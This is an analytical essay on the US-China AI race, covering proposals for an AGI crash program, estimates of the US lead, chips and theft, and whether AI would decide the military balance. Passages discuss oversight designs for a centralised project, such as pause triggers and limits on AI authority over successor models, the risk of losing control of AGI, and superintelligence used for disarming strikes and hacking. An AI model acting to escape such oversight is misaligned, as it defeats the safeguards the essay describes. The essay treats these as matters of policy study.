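In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go, and Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commission cited an estimate that state-led investment in China's semiconductor industry had passed $150 billion since 2014, and noted that a state-backed fund had raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. It also cited a count that found 119 AI-related contracts among almost 2,000 awarded by the Chinese armed forces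 between April and November 2020. Of the 119, 38 per cent were for autonomous vehicles.

This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI and use it in war, but weak evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first. A government might subsidise chips because it wants AGI, or because it fears export controls will cut off its phone and car makers. The military contracts predate ChatGPT by about two years, and the commission cautioned that they were a dated and partial sample.

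Some of the chapter's evidence suggests that China was not racing to build AGI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that there were too many models and that they wasted computing power. A Chinese Manhattan Project would presumably have pooled that computing power. China's internet regulator also required developers to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave politically "safe" answers. One might expect a government racing to build AGI to lighten that burden. The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models.

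The journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation on the day it appeared, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter Obsolete. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, but argued that if the commissioners had solid evidence, they should have included it.

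The commissioners may have known more than they published, because the commission sometimes puts what it learns from briefings in a classified annex. But the public can't weigh secret evidence, and the commissioners did not appeal to any when they later defended the recommendation.

Lovely also noted that the 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in today's money. A market forecast he cited already expected $155 billion, so the target looked to him like ordinary industrial growth. He added that Chinese leaders had recently shown more concern about AI safety. This evidence isn't conclusive either. A revenue target from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after large language models had changed most people's expectations of AI, and Lovely himself warned that governments exaggerate their willingness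 to cooperate. But the commission was proposing an emergency program, so it had more of a duty to show that there was an emergency.

He also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes are embarrassing but don't affect the strategic argument. His objection to the definition of AGI is more serious. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, and added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second comes close to superintelligence. The two could be years apart, so the goal of a program to acquire AGI needs to specify which one is meant.

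Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison supports demanding evidence before a military build-up, but it doesn't show whether this particular claim is false.

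The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in a comment that Lovely added to his article. Gwern relied on the account of Steve Hsu, an American long known for talking up Chinese science, who had returned from meetings with investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu had the impression that nobody there was running an AGI crash program and that many expected to catch up cheaply after the Americans had done the hard part. If so, Gwern argued, an American race might create the rival it was supposed to beat. If the United States got AGI a year or two early and Beijing responded with an emergency program, Washington could try to wreck that program, license AGI to China, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth. Gwern saw no sign that those calling for a race had decided which it should do.

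### What the commissioners said in 2025

Two commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025), published on 4 February. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised American observers with how capable its models were. Michael Kuiken, who had put the AGI proposal to his colleagues, said the United States should assume that China's advances could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected.

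This is a better argument than Helberg's because it does not require China to be racing already. If being second would be disastrous and warning might come too late, it can make sense to start early on incomplete evidence. But because the argument applies whatever China is doing, Americans who rely on it have no way of discovering that they were wrong to start. It also leaves out the harm that would result if Gwern is right that starting would provoke China.

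Axios also asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "we're gonna have to confront". His preference is reasonable, but it assumes that some government will be in control, which was the point in doubt. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said the lack of regulation did not worry him at that stage. He would have been more concerned if the United States had been complacent while China surged ahead.

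Kuiken was more definite about how the program would work. He said it would have to run on contracts with AI companies, much as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had relied on private contractors, and that the executive branch would work out the details.

### How a crash program could work

Kuiken's comparison is correct but incomplete. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, but the government owned the works and the plutonium. An AI contract would have to settle who owns the finished model's weights, who may use the model, and whether the company can sell it to other customers. The commission left these terms open, though they matter more than whether there is a contract at all.

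At one extreme, the government only funds companies and helps them get supplies, and the companies keep their models. This arrangement is closest to the two measures the commission named. It would be quick to start, but the companies would go on racing one another.

The other extreme is a single project under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, described a legal route to it through the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. A president could use these powers to give the project most of the country's AI chips. No company outside the project could then train a frontier model, even without formal nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that a literal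 reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that its feasibility in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

She took no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Her proposals, drawn from interviews with specialists, are for making such a project less dangerous if it happens:

- Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.
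- Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need a positive case for safety before moving to each new stage.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one more access.
- Auditors and a separate risk team would check the work and estimate the chance of catastrophe.
- One group would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, including stolen weights, threats of attack and attempts by insiders to seize power.
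- Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- A research plan would limit how much authority AI systems could have over the development of their successors.

She suggested sending urgent reports through a channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to warn the president and other top officials of grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

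The pause is hard to reconcile with the commission's wording. A director whom Congress has told to race to AGI will find it difficult to tell Congress that the race should stop. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the leaders to be free to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they found it could not be done safely, and to plan from the start for what would follow success. She thought the result should be non-violent, leave adversaries their sovereignty and not provoke retaliation, but admitted this might be impossible.

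Security would be a problem under any design. Harris and Harris (2025) based *America's Superintelligence Project*, published by the consultancy Gladstone AI, on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers, data-centre builders and others. They concluded that the Chinese government had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. They cited public cases, including a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, and laboratory insiders who told them foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. The public cases show a serious problem, but the claim about every laboratory depends on anonymous interviews in a partly redacted document, so outsiders can't check it.

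If Harris and Harris are even roughly right, giving more money to the existing laboratories would partly pay for Chinese progress. They wanted a new data centre designed for security from the beginning, because nobody can properly add security later. American data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could be used for spying or sabotage, and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, yet Harris and Harris also thought the country might have to start building within months. The program would therefore have to wait for trustworthy parts or risk building with compromised ones.

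They also saw a need for oversight, with something like the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. But besides racing, their project would be tied from the start to counterintelligence operations that disrupted similar projects abroad. A rival who learned of this could hardly see the project as just a large research program.

### What the money would buy

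The commission gave no budget, but its reference to the Manhattan Project suggests one. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how large a model the United States could train if it spent on that scale.

The Manhattan Project at its peak cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo program peaked at about 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion. Their main calculation uses the Apollo figure, for three years. They assumed that:

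- 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware;
- a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second in the first year, and 30 per cent more each year after that;
- the final training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds;
- the chips do useful work 40 per cent of the time;
- using less precise numbers in the calculations doubles their speed.

The improvement in hardware makes three years' spending worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times the first year's. The total number of operations in the training run is then

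0.8 × 3.99 × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

A budget equal to the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would pay for half that, about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. Berg and Ho estimate that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the smaller budget would pay for a run about 2,800 times as large and the larger budget for one about 5,600 times as large. They also projected Nvidia's sales of AI chips and assumed that one project got most of the American share, which gave 3 × 10²⁹. Their headline estimate, which lies between the results of the two methods, is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's. They thought this would be about two years ahead of the existing trend.

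Such a run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They did not expect this to stop the project, because American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim priority.

As the comparison with Nvidia's sales shows, private companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as the Apollo-scale budget would provide. The government would therefore contribute more by concentrating the chips than by funding them. Berg and Ho estimated that putting the country's AI computing under one organisation would by itself allow a training run four or five times as large, equivalent to about a year of progress. Priority funding without a merger would forgo much of this gain.

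Their estimate is about computing power, and no one knows whether a training run of that size would produce AGI. They listed other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start the project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. Buying so much hardware at once would raise its price. Engineers also have to run smaller experiments before they risk an enormous one, and extra money doesn't speed these up much.

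### What the government did

No program of the kind the commission described had appeared by early October 2026. The Trump administration adopted parts of the idea and some of its language for other purposes.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, comes closest to the commission's view of the stakes, since it treats AI as a race that the United States must win. It recommended more than 90 federal actions, including faster permits for data centres and power lines, exports of American AI to allies, and secure data centres for military and intelligence work. It also proposed agreements to give the Defense Department priority access to computing power, which resembles the DX rating but would apply only in a national emergency. The plan left development to competing companies and did not create a government project to build AGI.

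In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for training scientific AI models and automating research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Like the program the commission had wanted, the mission is a government effort compared to the Manhattan Project, but its goal is faster science. A president can't appropriate money by executive order, so the mission depends on funding from Congress.

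The USCC submitted its *2025 Report to Congress* on 18 November 2025, with chapters on China's use of supply chains as a weapon and its push to dominate energy. Both subjects matter to a crash program, which would need more power than a large city uses and parts that Harris and Harris feared were compromised.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a March paper from one of the commission's research groups, is harder to reconcile with the recommendation. It repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, but its main concern was China's factories. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and these need less computing power to use. As manufacturers adopt them, they generate industrial data that their competitors don't have and depend less and less on the most advanced chips. The paper concluded that even successful controls on the computing power used for training might not stop China from gaining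 this advantage. If so, the United States could train the most capable model first and still fall behind in using AI in manufacturing. A supporter of the 2024 recommendation could reply that real AGI would make up for a shortage of factory data, but they would need to argue for that claim. The commission's 2026 annual report had not appeared by the beginning of October.

By then the administration's attention had shifted to keeping the companies under control. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord deals with a subject the commission's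 recommendation left out, but it has little to do with the recommendation itself, since it neither funds AGI nor pools the companies' computing power.

On 4 October, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026), Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The name would suit a crash program, which would probably begin in an office close to the president, but the force could equally become a body that supervises the accord. Clayton would need Congress to provide both multiyear contracts and a large appropriation to run the project the commission had in mind.

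## How large is the democracies' lead, and can it be kept?

The first of the six premises is that the coalition is ahead in AI and can stay ahead. American companies built every model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index from 2023 through 2025, so in practice the coalition's lead is the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Most estimates from 2026 put that gap at four to eight months, while Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead.

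### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. They take a new Chinese model, find the American model that first reached the same level, and count the months between the two releases. Besides Epoch AI, two government testing bodies have published estimates: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

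| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models, 2023–2025, many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, January–May 2026, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, general ability | About 6 months |
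| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is the average time by which the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It is the easiest figure to misread, because it looks like a gap between countries. The two gaps are similar, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Google and OpenAI also release open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some models, such as Qwen3-Max, private.

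The estimated lag also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. A third method is to divide the average gap in scores, 8 points, by the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year. That gives a lag of about seven months.

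These results differ partly because developers release models at intervals. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly, so anyone measuring the lag has to choose between the leader just above it and the one just below. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6's lag is therefore eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

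A larger problem is that developers can tune their models to public tests. The Beijing company Z.ai had claimed that its model GLM-5.2 was nearly as good at coding as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished software test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a well-known public software test, the three scored 75, 87 and 81 respectively. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. If so, the true lag could be closer to eight months than to four.

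Percentages can mislead in a similar way. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported Stanford's AI Index finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. When both models get nearly everything right, a small difference in score can represent many months of work. On one of CAISI's tests of school mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but those scores are little evidence of which model is better at research.

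AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills, but its tests are demanding. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it matched models released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so on these tests China was catching up. AISI cautioned that two American models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and that nobody yet knew how long open models would take to match them.

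CAISI's chart from the spring showed the gap widening, but an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which that index ranked third in the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said that China had caught up and that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By mid-September, as American companies released newer models, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

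A lag looks shortest just after the follower releases a model and longest just after the leader does. Fedasiuk was writing at the moment most favourable to China. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months.

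All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or competitive reasons, so their real lead may be longer. Chinese companies could do the same, but they have less opportunity because they tend to publish their models' weights.

### How far short of two years?

One way to see what a lead is worth is to use the time horizon, a measure developed by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's horizon longer by a factor of

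2^(L/D).

Several recent estimates put D, the time it takes for the length of tasks AI models can do to double, at about four months. At that rate, a four-month lead lets the leader's model do tasks twice as long as its rival's, an eight-month lead four times as long, and a 24-month lead 64 times as long. If the leader's model could do 16-hour tasks, a rival four months behind could do eight-hour tasks, and a rival two years behind could do 15-minute tasks.

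The calculation assumes that both countries improve at the same steady rate, and that a lag in general test scores is the same as a lag in time horizon. It is also sensitive to the doubling time. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate a two-year lead is a factor of only 11. With a doubling time of three months, the same lead is a factor of 256. For these doubling times, a four-month lead is a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5.

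Nobody can check the comparison directly for the newest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours that spring. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks in a test, its score shows only its minimum ability, so two models can both exceed that minimum and still differ greatly.

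The shortfall matters most for safety. After the six-month pause Aschenbrenner imagined, a coalition with an eight-month lead would be only two months ahead, and one with a four-month lead would be two months behind. The evidence supports the claim that the democracies are ahead, but they don't have the healthy lead his plan relies on.

### Chips and electricity

In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that China had a clear path to competing by building more than the United States and stealing its methods. China could already make chips with the 7-nanometre process, which he considered good enough because Nvidia had used it for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's equivalent chip cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He did not consider this a great handicap, because making the processor accounts for less than 5 per cent of the price of an Nvidia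 chip, and chips account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. He thought there was a reasonable chance that China could produce such chips on a large scale within a few years.

China has made the chips, but far fewer than Nvidia, which sells millions a year. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

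Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that stayed just below the first limits. In December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need, which Aschenbrenner had been puzzled to find uncontrolled. The Trump administration then loosened the controls. In May 2025 it scrapped the Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world, as Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the 2024 forecasts. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been selling there.

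Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprives Huawei of customers. American sales could slow Huawei's growth if it lacks customers. But if Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, as Kessler's figure suggests, each H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei, and the sales reduce the democracies' lead in return for revenue.

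Aschenbrenner had hoped for the opposite policy. He also warned against building AI data centres in dictatorships that offered easy money. Yet by Dubach's account, the administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure have been much more accurate than his political ones. This matters for the first premise because a government has to maintain export controls for years, through changes of president and pressure from companies that want to sell.

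Aschenbrenner has been largely right about electricity. He expected power to become the main limit on the largest data centres, and observed that China had built roughly as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. American developers have since had to wait up to six years for large gas turbines, and Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single site. China added more than 400 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, much of it solar and wind, while the United States added about 50.

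China has too few chips for its advantage in electricity to have closed the gap in computing yet, but that could change. Even if Chinese chips need twice as much power for the same work, a country with plenty of power can use more of them. The American lead would therefore be much less safe if Huawei solved its production problems before American companies solved their power problems.

### Copying and theft

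Epoch's estimates don't fit well with the large advantage that Aschenbrenner expected from the West's better algorithms. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many, yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 5 points lower on the index, equivalent to about four months of progress. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training computation. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and none of these estimates includes the experiments that come before a final training run.

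Chinese researchers may have been as inventive as American ones, or American methods may have leaked quickly. Some methods could have spread without spying, because researchers publish papers and competitors can work out a good deal from how a finished product behaves. A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models.

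Distillation can keep a follower close to the leader but probably can't put it ahead, because the follower learns from what the leader has already released. American companies can keep their best models from Chinese developers by not selling access to anyone, but then they lose revenue and allies lose access.

Stolen weights are a worse danger, because they can eliminate a lead overnight. If a spy copied the best American model when China was seven months behind, the lag would drop to zero. Unless the stolen model could start China's own intelligence explosion, the lag could grow again as the American laboratory improved its model, because China would lack some of the knowledge that went into it. Aschenbrenner doubted that a lack of practical know-how would stop China, whose engineers have shown they can train large models.

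A thief would still need enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies of the stolen model. Export controls and laboratory security therefore reinforce each other, and neither is sufficient alone. A country with strict controls but poor security can still lose its best model, although the rival that steals it can run relatively few copies. Good security won't help much if the rival can buy all the chips it needs to build its own model.

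The lag in published tests is mild evidence that Chinese companies have not been releasing copies of the best American models. It doesn't rule out theft by an intelligence service that keeps what it steals to itself, so Harris and Harris, whose interviews pointed to regular theft, may still be right.

A lead of several months has lasted since 2023 despite this leakage, and it may well last longer. But it would have to at least triple to reach two years. Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months depended on tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and by late 2026 Washington had only begun to act against distillation.

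### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China has not been trying to reach superintelligence first, a full effort to do so might shrink the democracies' lead. Aschenbrenner used Google to make this point. It seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or go beyond it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" and to the risks. The Chinese phrase is the usual translation of AGI, but it can also mean AI with many uses.

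The Chinese government's most detailed recent plan is mainly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. They set no date for reaching AGI. JPMorganChase likewise describes the United States as concentrating on the most capable models, and China on rapid adoption at home, cheap open models that are good enough, and technology exports to developing countries.

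China's open-weight releases are also some evidence against a secret bid for dominance. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers, and a state would be unlikely to give rivals that kind of access to a strategic weapon. But releasing weights openly also suits a company that is behind and wants customers, and Beijing could stop the releases if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

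The public evidence suggests that China's government wants a strong AI industry and that a few Chinese companies have much larger ambitions. It does not show a state crash program for superintelligence. A secret program could exist, but it would need a great many chips. China is short of chips, and its companies are visibly using the ones they have for other things.

### Does describing a race create one?

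Some of Aschenbrenner's critics think essays like his could bring about the effort in Beijing that the essays warn of. These critics draw on securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in the 1990s. In this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secrecy, emergency spending and the use of force, then seem justified.

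In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears studied ten dangers that people had tried to present as threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. He found that the great powers tended to fail to deal with such a danger when each treated it as a matter of its own national security. In the 1940s, for example, fear of losing an atomic arms race outweighed fear of the bomb itself.

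The critics say that Aschenbrenner repeats this mistake by making China the main threat and the United States the country to protect. They argue that a government that accepts his account will seek superiority and treat a pause or a joint project as a concession to the enemy. In their view, calling the race a forecast is no defence, because the forecast can help cause the race.

They also doubt that a coalition would be able to use a lead to work on safety. To win support for a crash program, its leaders would have to convince officials that national survival depended on being first. They would later have to ask the same officials to slow down while the rival caught up. The Manhattan Project gives some reason for doubt. By the end of 1944 the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for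 reasons of conscience.

Aschenbrenner had addressed this objection before the critics raised it. He expected visible leaps in AI, such as trillion-dollar data centres and the automation of software engineering, to alert the Chinese leadership just as they would alert Washington. If so, the United States would gain nothing by staying silent and would lose time to prepare. Some evidence supports him. Beijing adopted its 2017 AI plan soon after AlphaGo's victory, although no American president had declared a race. American companies have also since spent enormous sums on AI without the government program that the critics thought such spending would need.

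But Chinese leaders can learn from advances in AI only that the technology matters. They might respond by starting a crash program, putting AI into factories, or proposing limits. They had more than two years after GPT-4 to notice what AI could do before they issued the AI Plus guidelines, and they chose adoption. That choice supports the critics' claim that a Chinese race to superintelligence is not inevitable.

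The critics have a weaker case that American essays would change Chinese policy. They have not shown that any essay has done so, and American actions have given Beijing stronger reasons for alarm. The chip controls of 2022 made self-sufficiency urgent for China well before Aschenbrenner published. An openly announced American project to reach superintelligence first would signal a race much more clearly than the chip controls or his essay did. Protecting model weights from theft does at least as much to preserve the lead as such a project would, and a government can require it through ordinary regulation without announcing a race.

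## Would a lead in AI decide the military balance?

A coalition that keeps its lead in AI still has to turn it into military power, and its main rivals, China and Russia, have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thought the lead would be enough even against nuclear powers. He wrote in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could retaliate, with few casualties on the owner's side.

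### Four routes to dominance

Aschenbrenner described several ways AI could bring military dominance. One is faster weapons research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, as if an army had gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Another is superhuman hacking that cripples much of an enemy's forces. A third is mass production, with robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The last is finding and disabling the enemy's nuclear weapons, which would use all the other methods.

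These routes take very different amounts of time. Hacking needs little beyond computers, which is why Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months might be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. New weapons take longer because they need prototypes, trials and factories. Aschenbrenner's benchmark for a decisive advantage was the 20 to 30 years of military technology that he thought separated the United States from Iraq in 1991. To gain that much during a two-year lead, the leader would have to develop weapons 10 to 15 times as fast as its rival. With a six-month lead, about what most 2026 estimates give, it would have to develop them 40 to 60 times as fast, and its military would have to field them before the lead ended.

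The economic route is slower still. Aschenbrenner found it plausible that growth could reach tens of per cent a year. Suppose the leader's economy grows by 30 per cent a year for two years while its rival's grows by 3 per cent. The leader's relative size increases by a factor of

(1.3 / 1.03)² ≈ 1.6.

If the rival then gets the same technology and grows just as fast, the ratio stops changing. The ratio would reach ten only after ten years of such unequal growth. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are still real limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

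### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed the result to guided munitions, stealth, better sensors and better tank sights.

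The political scientist Stephen Biddle had rejected that explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He pointed out that US Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks, without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in the newest tanks regularly fought mock battles against a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, and almost always lost.

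Many Iraqi conscripts surrendered, but the Republican Guard held its positions and even counterattacked. Its mistakes contributed more to the Iraqi defeat than any unwillingness to fight. Guard units piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stopped no shells and made the positions visible from thousands of metres away. Their forward observers failed to warn them of the American approach, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when the shooting began.

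Biddle used a detailed computer reconstruction of one engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting, to see what would have happened if these conditions had been different. Biddle reported these simulated American losses:

| Conditions in the simulation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | Almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
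| Iraqis get warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, but Americans have no thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis make both mistakes, but Americans advance in a straggling formation | More than 25 |

If the Iraqis had avoided both mistakes, the Americans would have lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons multiply the damage from an opponent's errors but do much less against an opponent who makes few. A simulation of one battle in a sandstorm can't show how wars in general will go, but its result fits the Marines' experience and the results in the Mojave.

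The table also partly supports Aschenbrenner. A single mistake was enough to ruin the Iraqis, and their opponents' better technology left them less room for error. He could also reply that superintelligence would supply the skill as well as the weapons, by planning operations and controlling the drones. But then he could not use the Gulf War as evidence, since no army in 1991 had machines that supplied skill. China would also have capable AI to correct its mistakes, even if it was some months behind, and it has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not.

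### From invention to a working force

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, not always the ones that led in inventing it. Germany led in much of the science behind the industries of the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and mechanised more of its economy. The spread took decades. On this argument, a country with the best model but few organisations able to use it could lose ground to one with a slightly worse model in every factory and regiment. China's emphasis on adoption would be a reasonable way to compete for power.

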